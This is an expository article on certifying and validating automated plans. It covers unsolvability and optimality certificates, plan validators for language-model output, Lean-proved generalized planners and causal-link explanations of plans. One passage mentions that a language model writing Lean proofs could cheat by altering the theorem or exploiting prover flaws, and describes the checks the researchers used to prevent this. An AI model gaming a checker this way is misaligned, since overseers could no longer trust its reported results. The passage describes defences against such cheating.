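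The set of reachable states may be far too big to write down, so the certificate uses a logical formula to describe a simpler set that contains it. Suppose rockfalls have closed the roads from the ridge and the plain to the crater. This formula proves that the rover's task has become unsolvable:

not at crater, and no sample, and no open road to the crater from the base, the ridge or the plain

No drive can reach the crater, because each would need an open road that the formula excludes. Taking a sample requires the rover to be in the crater, and no action opens a road. The formula also describes impossible states, such as the rover being at the base and on the plain at once. Including them is harmless, because no action leads from them out of the set either.

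To check such a formula automatically, a verifier builds a second formula for each action that relates the state before the action to the state after it, then tests whether a state inside the set can lead to one outside. This test can be very slow for arbitrary formulas. Eriksson and colleagues identified several restricted types of formula for which the time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate and the task. They also showed how to split a large set into parts so that the verifier needs to consider only a few at once.

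Many planning methods can produce these certificates, including several kinds of heuristic search, in which estimates of the remaining distance to the goal guide the planner. In experiments, Eriksson and colleagues found the extra work for the planner "tolerable". Verification took a lot of computation but was feasible. Before this, nobody could routinely check reports of unsolvability, so the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks had to discourage guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task as unsolvable.

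These certificates are for programs to check. A person who reads the set of states that proves a task unsolvable may not learn which requirement to give up.

### Writing the proof during the search

Certificates of optimality came later. According to Dold and colleagues, the only work before theirs was a 2023 paper by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson that proposed two methods. One required an exponentially larger version of the task, and the other suited only some planning algorithms.

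Dold and colleagues instead express the invariant with *pseudo-Boolean constraints*. These are inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1, such as

8*b*₃ + 4*b*₂ + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀ ≥ 9

If the *b*s are the binary digits of the cost so far, this means the cost is at least 9. The same notation can express facts about the state. For example, *x* + *y* ≥ 2 means that *x* and *y* are both true. An existing proof checker, VeriPB, can verify arguments in this form in time polynomial in the size of the proof.

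The complete check uses two programs. A plan validator confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost. A second verifier takes this cost as *B* and checks the proof that no plan costs less than *B*. The verifier doesn't depend on the planner being correct, because a bug in the planner can at worst produce a proof that fails the check.

Dold and colleagues showed how to generate the proof with A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each state, A\* adds the cost of reaching it to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always explores the state with the lowest total next. If the estimates are never too high, the first plan it selects is optimal. By then, every state that A\* has discovered belongs to one of two groups:

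- A\* has explored the state, so the proof can record the lowest cost of reaching it and list what each applicable action does next.
- A\* has not explored the state, because the estimate shows that any plan through it would cost at least as much as the plan already found. The method that produced the estimate must prove this.

Together, the two groups supply the invariant. A\* determines the value of *B* only when it finishes, so during the search it writes placeholders into the proof and defines them at the end.

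Dold and colleagues calculated that writing the proof multiplies the running time of A\* by at most a constant factor, provided that the same holds for computing the estimates. They showed that this holds for one common type of estimate, which comes from solving simplified versions of the task in advance. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish whether the factor is 2 or 50. The proof also grows with the search, so if A\* explores a billion states, the proof has to cover all of them.

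### Timed problems

Proving that a timed problem has no solution is even harder, because actions can overlap and start at any moment. Wang and Abdulaziz translate the problem into *timed automata* instead of changing a planner to produce certificates. These automata are machines with finitely many states and resettable clocks. An unverified program, TChecker, explores their possible behaviour and writes a certificate, which a verified program then checks.

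The translation is complex enough to contain mistakes, so Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the machines can reach a goal state. Therefore, if the machines cannot reach one, there is no plan. The converse doesn't have to hold. The translation checks some numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action, so the machines may reach a goal state even when the problem has no plan. In that case, the system fails to prove unsolvability, but it doesn't produce a false result.

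The proofs and code total about 43,000 lines. AI models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numbers. Who wrote a proof matters little when the kernel checks every inference, but people still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement.

Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 problems, allowing 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each. It proved 75 of them unsolvable. Among the unverified systems they compared it with, the best proved 146 unsolvable, and the well-known model checker UPPAAL proved 66. Most failures came from running out of time or memory.

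A verdict of "unsolvable" also depends on the definition of a plan. The definition used here does not let two copies of the same action overlap. If the real equipment can run two copies at once, a solution might exist that this definition excludes.

### Errors before the search begins

All these certificates start from a *grounded* task, in which particular objects have replaced the variables. The program that produces this task, called a grounder, is usually complex because it tries to leave out actions that can never happen. With four places, for example, the rover's drive action has 16 versions, but only eight follow an open road.

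If a bug also removed "drive base ridge", the cheapest remaining plan would go out by the plain and return by the ridge, at a cost of 11. A validator working from the original model would correctly accept this plan, and the planner could supply a correct proof that no plan in the grounded task costs less. Both checks would succeed, although the original task has a plan that costs 9. A missing action can also make a solvable task look unsolvable. Wang and Abdulaziz list their own grounder among the parts that users must still trust.

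In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "trust gap". Their grounder records every change it makes, such as replacing a statement about all objects with one statement for each relevant object. A separate checker repeats the changes one by one, rejects any that the rules don't allow, and compares the result with the grounder's output. Recording the changes took little extra time, and checking them usually made the total time two to three times as long.

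The system works on problems in first-order logic rather than PDDL, so planners can't use it directly. Nobody has yet formally verified the checker, though Van Caudenberg and colleagues kept it small to make verification feasible. Memory is the more immediate limit. Some proofs are millions of lines long, and the checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 problems that the grounder completed.

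## Using validators on plans written by language models

A symbolic planner tests preconditions as it builds a plan, so an invalid plan means its code has a bug. A language model writes a plan as text without necessarily testing any preconditions, so it can produce an invalid plan even when it is working normally. That plan may look just like a valid one.

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models. The leading models of the time solved very few of them. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan reliably on their own, and proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a language model suggests plans and external programs check them.

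Later models do much better. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 (2025) matched LAMA, a strong symbolic planner, on standard competition tasks. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) solved about 97% without help and the smaller GPT-5-mini (2025) solved about 77%, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). Even at 97%, about one plan in 33 is wrong, so the plans still need to be checked.

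### Filtering out invalid plans

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Give the language model the domain model and the problem description, and ask for a plan.
2. Run a validator on the answer.
3. Accept the plan if it is valid. Otherwise, discard it and ask again, or give the task to a symbolic planner.

Every plan that passes the validator is valid in the domain model, however weak the language model is. A weaker language model only reduces the number of plans that pass.

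Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B (2024) on 40 tasks from Blocksworld, a domain in which a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks. Their validator accepted 27 of the plans, or 67.5%. They then replaced the names of all facts and actions with meaningless ones. This didn't change what any action required or did, but the number of valid plans fell to 16, or 40%. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks. The model never declined to give a plan, even for the tasks it failed.

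Asking again helps only if the model gives a different answer. Debnath and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness, so a repeated request would probably have produced the same plan.

They also tried deciding in advance which tasks to give to Qwen and which to a symbolic planner, using the number of objects to measure difficulty. This solved 64%, 32% and 64% of the tasks in three domains of 100 tasks each. After they adjusted the cut-off using 140 of Qwen's earlier results, it solved 86%, 77% and 85%. Checking Qwen's plans with a validator makes this guess unnecessary. The symbolic planner could solve every task, so calling it whenever the validator rejected a plan would have solved them all, though some of Qwen's attempts would have been wasted.

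### Returning the first failed action

A validator can also help the language model to correct its plan:

1. Simulate the plan until an action fails or the plan ends.
2. Tell the model which action failed and why, or which goals remain unmet.
3. Ask for a new plan and validate it.
4. Stop when a plan is valid or the attempts run out.

The simulation stops at the first failure because later failures may just result from it, as in the rover plan with a missing step.

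The feedback varies in detail. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), one message from VAL reads "(stack a b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 3". *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure game in which a model planned to open a chest that was already open. The feedback identified the failed command and listed the commands that were possible at that point. The model's next plan took the required object from the chest and reached the goal. The system in *GAVEL* (2026) makes some repairs without the language model, such as inserting a movement towards an object that a robot is too far away to grasp.

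The designer also has to decide what the system does if every plan it tries fails the check. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), the system checks up to five plans, and if none passes, the agent acts without an approved plan. This rule is acceptable in a benchmark that counts failures, but it would be a poor one for a machine that could cause damage.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) compares feedback during planning with corrections collected beforehand. The prompt describes small routines, such as one that lists the possible moves from a square, and the language model has to write out what each routine would return. On training tasks, a symbolic program finds the first action that isn't allowed and adds the correct answer for that situation to the prompt. For example, it might add that the only possible moves from square (3,4) are north and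 south. In most of the domains, the program also corrects the first wasteful action. After 60 training tasks, the prompt no longer changes, and the model gets one attempt at each test task, without feedback.

The table shows how often DeepSeek V3 (2024) reached the goal using only allowed actions, with 100 test tasks per domain:

| Domain | Feedback on each action during planning | New prompt without corrections | New prompt with corrections |
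|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid | 45% | 33% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 5% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban grid without boxes | 13% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 51% | 48% | 66% |

Feedback during planning made little difference, as the same method without a validator scored only 0 to 6 percentage points lower. The collected corrections helped in every domain, but only slightly in the maze. In Kumar and Cohen's headline comparison on the grid, the method scored 89% and the best alternative 59%, but a plan counted as "valid" if all its actions were allowed, even if it missed the goal. If the plan must also reach the goal, the best alternative scores 45%.

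This distinction matters most in Sokoban. With one box, 46% of the plans contained only allowed actions, but only 20% reached the goal. Pushing a box into a corner is allowed but can make the task unsolvable, so the first failed action may come long after the real mistake, or no action may fail at all.

The source of the corrections also matters. With corrections from the symbolic program, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) solved 55 of 100 maze tasks. It solved 35 when Kumar and Cohen randomly corrupted half of those corrections, and 35 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) wrote the corrections instead.

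### Using the verdict as a reward in training

Developers can also use a validator's verdicts to train the language model. The model writes several plans for the same task, and each is scored using the validator's checks. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the group's average. Unlike training on example plans, this method doesn't penalise a valid plan for differing from the example.

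Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, applied this method to Qwen3-1.7B (2025), a small model, with VAL as the validator. The scores were:

- 1.0 for a valid plan
- 0.1 for a plan that could be executed but missed the goal
- −0.1 for a plan with an unsatisfied precondition
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure

At first, the model wrote too few good plans for these rewards to be useful, so Belcamino and colleagues began with one round of training on example plans from a symbolic planner, covering ten domains. After this round, about 52% of the model's plans were valid. A further round with VAL's rewards raised the figure to 78.1% on 1,000 new tasks from the same domains. Three rounds on example plans, written in a more standard format, gave 82.9%. The reward method needed fewer rounds, but the round with rewards took about five times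 as long as a round on example plans.

On 500 tasks from two domains that were not in the training data, neither method produced a valid plan. Most of the actions were allowed, but the plans went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal. The small reward for executable plans that miss the goal is probably not the main cause, because the model trained only on examples behaved the same way.

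The experiment shows that a high rate of valid plans in familiar domains can be a poor predictor of the rate in unfamiliar ones. It covers only one small model and two unfamiliar domains, so it doesn't show that larger models would fail too.

### Valid plans that cost too much

A validator will accept a plan with a long detour. When cost matters, the training system described in *ProtoReasoning* (2025) therefore counts a plan as correct only if VAL accepts it and its cost matches the optimum found by a symbolic planner.

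Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, compared Gemini 3 Pro (2025) with LAMA on Blocksworld tasks whose optimal cost they could calculate. Each task required building one tower from certain goal blocks. In most of the tasks, no two goal blocks started in the same tower, and the optimal number of actions was

C = Σ 2*d*(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1)

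where *n* is the number of goal blocks, *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*, and the sum covers all goal blocks. Removing a block takes two actions, as does placing each goal block except the lowest, which stays where it is. In the simplest task of one set, the two goal blocks had seven and three blocks on top of them, so the optimal cost was 2 × 10 + 2 = 22.

VAL checked Gemini's plans. LAMA, which looks for good plans but doesn't guarantee optimal ones, had 60 seconds per task:

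| What made the tasks harder | Tasks | Gemini: valid | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and taller towers, more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Gemini solved more tasks than LAMA in every set, although LAMA might have solved more with a longer time limit. Gemini's plans were less efficient when each tower contained two goal blocks. With eight towers, for example, Gemini needed 110 actions, while LAMA found an optimal plan with 84.

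Gemini also failed on 113 of the 174 tasks, and the length of a plan didn't always reveal the failure. For one task with an optimal cost of 1,284, it wrote an invalid plan with exactly 1,284 actions. Finding the error would take a validator or a reader willing to check the plan action by action. Most domains have no simple formula for the optimal cost, so a claim that a language model's plan is optimal would need a certificate from another program.

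### Proving a plan-writing program correct

A user can also ask a language model for a *generalized plan*, a program that takes any task in a domain and returns a plan for it. For the rover, such a program might search for a route along open roads, drive to the crater, take the sample and drive back the same way. A validator can check each plan the program produces, but showing that the program works on every map requires a proof.

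Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6-Sol (2026) write both the programs and proofs that they always work. They used Lean, a programming language and theorem prover that, like Isabelle, has a small kernel to check proofs. Their method has four steps:

1. A conventional program translates the domain model from PDDL into Lean.
2. The language model turns a written strategy into a Lean program called *solve*.
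3. Lean checks the code, and VAL checks the program's plans for six small tasks. The language model corrects any errors.
4. The language model writes a proof that *solve* works for every permitted task, and Lean's kernel checks it.

The theorem is that, for every initial state *s* and goal *g*,

permitted(*s*, *g*) ⇒ *solve*(*s*, *g*) is a valid plan from *s* to *g*

A person has to define which tasks are permitted. In a domain about tightening nuts, where each spanner works only once, the definition must require at least as many spanners as nuts. For the rover program, it must require an open route to the crater. If the definition permits an unsolvable task, the theorem is false and no proof exists. If no task satisfies the definition, the theorem is trivially true and useless. It is therefore worth checking the definition against tasks that people need to solve.

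The language model could also cheat by changing the theorem, assuming what it should prove or exploiting a flaw in Lean's tools. To prevent this, Stein and colleagues checked that the theorem's wording was unchanged and that the proof used only standard axioms. They also rejected code that changed Lean's notation, and they rechecked the finished proof from scratch.

GPT-5.6-Sol produced accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains. Writing the program and the proof took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. In the other domain, which involved transport, the program solved every easy and medium test task from a 2023 competition, but the language model couldn't prove that the program always works. Stein and colleagues supplied strategies already known to work in nearly every domain, so the experiment mainly tested whether the model could write programs and proofs, not whether it could invent strategies.

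The theorem doesn't limit the cost of the plans, and the translator from PDDL is an ordinary Python program that could contain bugs. Running VAL on each finished plan with the original PDDL files would catch a translation error that made the plan invalid. *LeanPlan* (2026) takes a related approach that addresses cost. It combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that they never overestimate the remaining cost, which A\* requires to guarantee a lowest-cost plan.

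### Checks of format alone

Some programs described as plan validators don't use a domain model. Ozaki and Patel (2026), in *SPIN*, present a system that answers questions about industrial equipment by dividing the work among software agents. Each step of a plan has a task, an agent, a list of earlier steps that it depends on and an expected output. The SPIN validator checks four things:

- The lists of tasks, agents, dependencies and outputs have the same length.
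- The steps are numbered consecutively from 1.
- Each step depends only on earlier steps.
- Every agent is on a list of known agents.

If a plan fails a check, the language model receives the errors and tries again. This feedback raised the number of plans by Llama 4 Maverick (2025) that passed all the checks from 98 of 141 to all 141. For a GPT-OSS model (2025), the number rose only from 3 to 24.

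SPIN's format checks don't test whether a step is possible or whether the plan achieves its purpose. Over 261 requests, the average share of tasks accomplished was 0.706 with the full SPIN system and 0.638 with the original system. The improvement isn't due to the format checks alone, because SPIN also stops work early when a language model judges that there is enough information to answer.

Suppose a rover plan has three correctly numbered steps: drive to the ridge, take the sample and drive back to the base. If each step depends on the one before and the rover is a known agent, the plan passes every SPIN check, but VAL would reject it because the rover must be at the crater to take the sample. The SPIN checks test whether the software can read the plan and assign its steps, while VAL tests whether the plan is valid in the domain model. The domain model may be wrong, especially if a language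 model wrote it, so the plan could pass VAL and still be wrong.

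## Showing what each action in a plan is for

A validator can confirm that the ridge plan reaches the goal, but a person who has to approve it may also want to know why the rover goes to the ridge. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan used a particular action rather than leaving it out. Part of the answer is what the action makes possible later in the plan.

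### Following causal links to the goal

Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, define a causal link as a triple

⟨*a*ᵢ, *f*, *a*ⱼ⟩

in which action *a*ᵢ makes the fact *f* true, the later action *a*ⱼ requires *f*, and no action between them affects *f*. Many planners don't record these links, but a program can extract them from a finished plan in polynomial time:

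1. Treat the initial state as an extra first action that makes all the initial facts true, and the goal as an extra last action that requires all the goal facts.
2. For each fact that an action requires, search backwards for the latest action that made it true.
3. Record a link between the two actions.

The rover plan has eleven links. Five start from the initial state, which supplies the rover's starting position and the four open-road facts that the plan uses. The other six start from the plan's own actions:

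| Action | Fact it makes true | What needs the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. drive base ridge | at ridge | 2. drive ridge crater |
| 2. drive ridge crater | at crater | 3. sample |
| 2. drive ridge crater | at crater | 4. drive crater ridge |
| 3. sample | has sample | the goal |
| 4. drive crater ridge | at ridge | 5. drive ridge base |
| 5. drive ridge base | at base | the goal |

To find out why the rover drives to the ridge, we start at action 1 and follow the links through actions 2 and 3 to the goal. In plain English, the rover drives to the ridge so that it can drive on to the crater. It must be in the crater to take the sample, which the goal requires.

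A second chain, through actions 2, 4 and 5, gives the answer that the rover drives to the ridge so that it can eventually be at the base. Every link in this chain is genuine, but the answer is useless because the rover started at the base. A program that explains plans therefore needs a way to choose between chains.

### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turned this idea into a formal system in which an explanation is a proof. They worked with plans that have both causal links and a hierarchy of tasks. Their system describes a plan with two kinds of statement:

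- CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) means that step *s* makes the fact *p* true for step *s′*.
- DR(*s*, *m*, *s′*) means that the planner introduced step *s* when it used method *m* to break down the larger task *s′*.

Four rules then determine when a step is "necessary", written Nec(*s*):

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step achieves a goal fact. |
| CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) and Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step supplies a fact to a necessary step. |
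| DR(*s*, *m*ₜₒₚ, top) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step was in the original request. |
| DR(*s*, *m*, *s′*) and Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*) | The step is part of a necessary larger task. |

In one example, a smartphone user wants to send someone a picture, and the plan begins by opening the photo album. The proof that this step is necessary has four stages. Opening the album allows the user to select a picture. Selecting a picture allows the user to press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of the larger task of sending the picture, and that task was the original request. The first two stages use causal links and the last two use the hierarchy.

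Further rules transfer causal links from small steps to the larger tasks that contain them. This allows shorter explanations, such as "the user displays the picture in order to send it". The goals in an explanation can also be too detailed. For example, the links support "We send the picture because the goal is to attach it to an e-mail", which is a strange reason. If the model defines "picture transferred" as a more general fact that e-mail, fax or a multimedia message can each achieve, the explanation can give that fact as the goal instead.

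The system can also prove why one step must come before another. Often the earlier step supplies a fact to the later one, but not always. The rover must take the sample before it drives away from the crater, not because sampling makes the drive possible, but because driving away deletes (at crater), which sampling requires. Planners of the type that Seegebarth and colleagues used look for such conflicts and add ordering constraints to prevent them, so a proof can cite the conflict.

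Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a plan with 26 actions, which the planner had produced by breaking down 21 larger tasks. The program had two seconds to find as many explanations as it could for each of these 47 steps. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961, and finished the search for 37 of the steps. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal. Finding an explanation is easy, but they left open how to choose a good one. They suggested considering its length, the user's experience and the importance of the steps it mentions. Ulm University's program *PANDA Explanation* is based on this work and translates the proofs into English or German.

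### The home-theatre assistant

*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), by Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, describes an assistant that uses these proofs to help people connect a television, an amplifier, a Blu-ray player and a satellite receiver. The planner works out which cable goes into which port, and the assistant presents the plan one step at a time, in text and speech. If the user asks why a step is there, the assistant constructs a proof and translates it using a text template for each rule. Most chains here follow a signal. Plugging a cable into the Blu-ray player gives the cable a video signal, which the next connection needs, and so on to the television.

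The assistant also uses causal links to decide whether an unexpected problem affects the rest of the plan. If a cable turns out to be broken, for example, it looks for links from a completed step to a step still to come. If the problem affects none of the facts in those links, the rest of the plan is still valid. Otherwise the planner repairs the plan, keeping the steps that the user has already carried out. The repaired plan may need adapters and look more complicated than the original, and the user is then likely to want an explanation.

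Bercher and colleagues tested the explanations on 59 people, using a slide show that imitated the assistant and followed a fixed course. Thirty participants saw two explanations and the other 29 saw none. The longer explanation traced the video signal from the Blu-ray player through an adapter and two cables to the television. Participants then rated how certain they were that their setup met the requirements, averaging 4.50 out of 5 with explanations and 4.66 without. The group with explanations also rated the assistant slightly lower overall, at 25.8 out of 30 against 27.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

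The ratings left little room for improvement, and participants saw the explanations whether or not they wanted them. Bercher and colleagues also point out that people can check a home theatre by switching it on. Confidence was a poor measure of success, because some participants felt certain despite forgetting to connect some cables. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people understand the plan or notice mistakes in it.

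### Actions with a use that the plan doesn't need

A causal chain shows that an action has a use in the plan, but the plan might work just as well without it. An action is *redundant* if the plan remains valid when we delete it, and a group of actions is redundant if the plan remains valid when we delete the whole group. In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (1993), Fink and Yang distinguish three standards that a plan can meet:

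- It is *backward justified* if a chain of causal links connects every action to the goal.
- It is *well-justified* if it contains no single redundant action.
- It is *perfectly justified* if it contains no redundant group of actions either.

Suppose someone has a kettle of hot water and wants a cup of hot water. The plan is to pour the water into the cup and then microwave it. Microwaving is the last action that makes the water hot, so it has a causal link to the goal. But the water was already hot, so the plan is backward justified without being well-justified. Seegebarth and colleagues describe a necessary step as one whose removal would stop the plan from working, but their four rules don't quite prove this, because a rule that relies on a causal link doesn't check whether another action could supply the same fact.

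Testing actions one at a time isn't enough either. Suppose the rover's plan begins with a pointless loop:

```
drive base ridge      2
drive ridge base      2
drive base ridge      2
drive ridge crater    2
sample                1
drive crater ridge    2
drive ridge base      2
```

Every action in the plan has a chain of causal links to the goal, and deleting any single action makes the plan invalid. Without the second action, the rover is still at the ridge when it is supposed to leave the base. But if we delete the first two actions together, the plan still works and its cost falls from 13 to 9. If a user asked why the rover drives back to the base in the second step, a program that follows causal links would answer that this allows the rover to drive to the ridge.

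Fink and Yang give a fast method that finds many such groups. It deletes one action, then every later action that has become impossible, and checks whether the remaining actions still reach the goal. This works for the rover's loop but can miss other groups. Finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-complete. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, proved that if a plan leaves the order of some actions open, even deleting a single action is NP-complete when the remaining actions may need new ordering constraints.

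Planners designed for speed often produce plans with redundant actions. Salerno and colleagues report extreme cases in which 50% of one planner's actions in a data-network domain, and 55% of another's in a hiking domain, were redundant. They create a new planning task from the old plan, in which a planner can keep or skip each action in turn. The optimal solution to this task is the lowest-cost valid plan that can be made by deleting actions from the original.

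Removing loops doesn't always produce the best plan. In one example, five actions each cost 1, and the first two cancel each other out. Deleting both leaves three actions. Deleting only the second makes two of the later actions unnecessary, so the best plan has two actions.

A plan without redundant actions can still cost more than necessary. If the rover travels via the plain in both directions, the plan costs 13, yet deleting any of its five actions, or any group of them, makes it invalid. An explanation of "drive base plain" would be just as sound as the one for "drive base ridge". "Sample" is the only action that every valid plan for the rover must contain. An explanation has to compare the plan with alternatives to justify choosing the ridge.

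### Putting a plan into words

Even if every action has a good reason, a list of all the reasons may be too long to read. Researchers call the translation of a plan into ordinary language *verbalization*. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, developed a program that describes the routes of a robot in an office building. It has three settings:

- *Abstraction* determines the vocabulary, from map coordinates, through distances and turns, to landmarks such as kitchens and corridors.
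- *Locality* restricts the description to a floor or the area around a landmark.
- *Specificity* determines whether the program describes each part of the route, summarises each floor or gives one overall statement.

One setting produces descriptions such as "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Another lists every corridor, lift and bridge on the way. Over 24 routes, detailed descriptions averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest type averaged 10 to 18. The test measured the length and content of the descriptions, not whether anyone found them useful.

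*PlanVerb* (2022), by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, extends these settings to plans in PDDL and adds one for the level of explanation. At the lowest level, it only lists the actions. Higher levels add causal links between neighbouring actions, then links to actions much later in the plan, and the goals that actions achieve. The modeller has to label each action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "from the ridge". A mistake in these labels could produce a false description of a valid plan.

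PlanVerb shortens plans by merging similar actions. Two drives in a row become one drive with a place in between, and "rover 2 travels" and "rover 3 travels" become one sentence about both. The table shows what this approach does to the rover plan:

| Level of detail | The plan in words | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | The rover drives from the base to the ridge and from the ridge to the crater. It takes the sample, drives to the ridge and drives to the base. | Costs and preconditions |
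| Merged drives | The rover drives to the crater via the ridge, takes the sample and drives back via the ridge. | Also where each drive begins and ends |
| Merged drives without places in between | The rover drives from the base to the crater, takes the sample and drives back to the base. | Also the route |
| Only actions that achieve a goal | The rover takes the sample and drives from the ridge to the base. | Also how it reaches the crater and gets back to the ridge |

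The third version could mislead the team member who remembers the direct road but doesn't know that it is closed, because it seems to confirm that the rover will use that road.

Canal and colleagues surveyed 42 people, showing them two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots. The first listed every action without reasons, while the second merged actions and gave reasons. When asked why certain actions were in the plan, more than 80% answered correctly with the second description, compared with about half with the first. They were also more confident with the second (5.67 against 4.11 out of 7). Because the second description was also shorter, the survey can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of brevity. The second description also supplied the kind of reasons the questions asked about, so the result shows that people can find and use written reasons, but not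 that they could detect a bad plan.

Plans can also be summarised without merging actions. In *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, Myers (2006) has the modeller describe the important properties of tasks and methods in advance. A program then uses these descriptions to report a plan's main strategic features and how it differs from other plans.

Newer systems use a language model to word their explanations. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RONAR, which narrates a robot's experience from several kinds of recorded data. It announces what the robot is doing and helps people analyse failures and recover from them. In tests, it outperformed earlier methods and made recovery more efficient. But a language model can write a fluent reason that has no basis in the plan. Filling a template from a causal link avoids this problem because the template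 can only express that link.

Some of these errors are easy to test for when a symbolic plan exists. One test translates the description back into actions and runs a validator on them. The third version of the rover plan fails at its first action because the road from base to crater is closed. The second version passes once "via the ridge" becomes two separate drives. Another test compares each stated reason with the list of causal links. "The rover goes to the ridge to recharge" would fail because no link involves charging. "The rover goes by the ridge because that is the cheapest route" would also fail, although it is true. Causal links describe only one plan, so checking this reason requires the costs of the other plans.

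## Answering "why this action rather than that one?"

If an operator asks why the rover drives to the ridge, a program can follow the causal links and answer that the rover needs to reach the crater. But the operator may already know that and be asking why the rover goes by the ridge rather than the plain. Questions of the form "why A rather than B?" are *contrastive*, and the alternative B is the *foil*.

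### Stated and unstated foils

People often leave out the foil, which can make a question ambiguous. Krarup and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

In his 2019 review of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller argues that a contrastive explanation is easier to give than a full causal one because it only has to cover what differs between the two cases. Fox, Long and Magazzeni had already applied the idea to planners in 2017. They suggested forcing the alternative action into the plan in place of the chosen one, planning again from the resulting state and comparing the costs of the two plans.

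To find out which foils people have in mind, Krarup and colleagues sorted the 168 questions that they had collected from 15 people. The participants had no background in planning. They watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They asked 157 "why" questions, six "what" questions and five "how" questions. Of the "why" questions, 151 fitted one of seven types:

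| Question | Times asked | What a plan with the foil must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 | Leave out A |
| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Use B at this point |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why is A used outside this period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Use A only within the period, if at all |
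| Why is A used at this time, rather than a given amount earlier or later? | 6 | Include A, but only before or after the new time |
| Why is A not used in this period? | 2 | Use A in the period, and at other times if useful |

The other six "why" questions were about matters such as the animation software.

Many of the 151 questions had no stated foil. If a participant asked only why an action was in the plan, Krarup and colleagues took the foil to be a plan without that action. For the second and third videos, they told participants to ask only about the plan's actions and decisions. This instruction probably didn't create the preference for "why", since 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were also "why" questions. But the preference may not hold in other settings. In a 2018 study that they cite, people watched a program play the strategy game StarCraft, and over 70% of their questions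 were "what" questions, mostly about information that the game hid from them.

### Planning again with the foil

The method of Krarup and colleagues has six steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint that the current plan violates.
2. Add the constraint to the model. The result is a *restricted model*.
3. Run the planner on the restricted model to get a *hypothetical plan*.
4. Validate the hypothetical plan against the original model.
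5. Show the user both plans and their costs.
6. Let the user accept a plan or ask another question.

If Π is the original model and φ the constraint, the restricted model Π × φ has to meet this condition:

every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π, and satisfies φ

PDDL2.1 has no direct way to forbid an action, so the second step uses a *compilation*, which expresses the constraint through ordinary facts and effects. Suppose the operator asks, "Why does the rover drive from the base to the ridge, rather than not doing so?" The compilation introduces a new kind of fact, *not-driven*, and makes every drive delete it for the road in question:

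```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?from)
                     (open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from))
               (at ?to)
               (not (not-driven ?from ?to))
               (increase (total-cost) (cost ?from ?to))))
```

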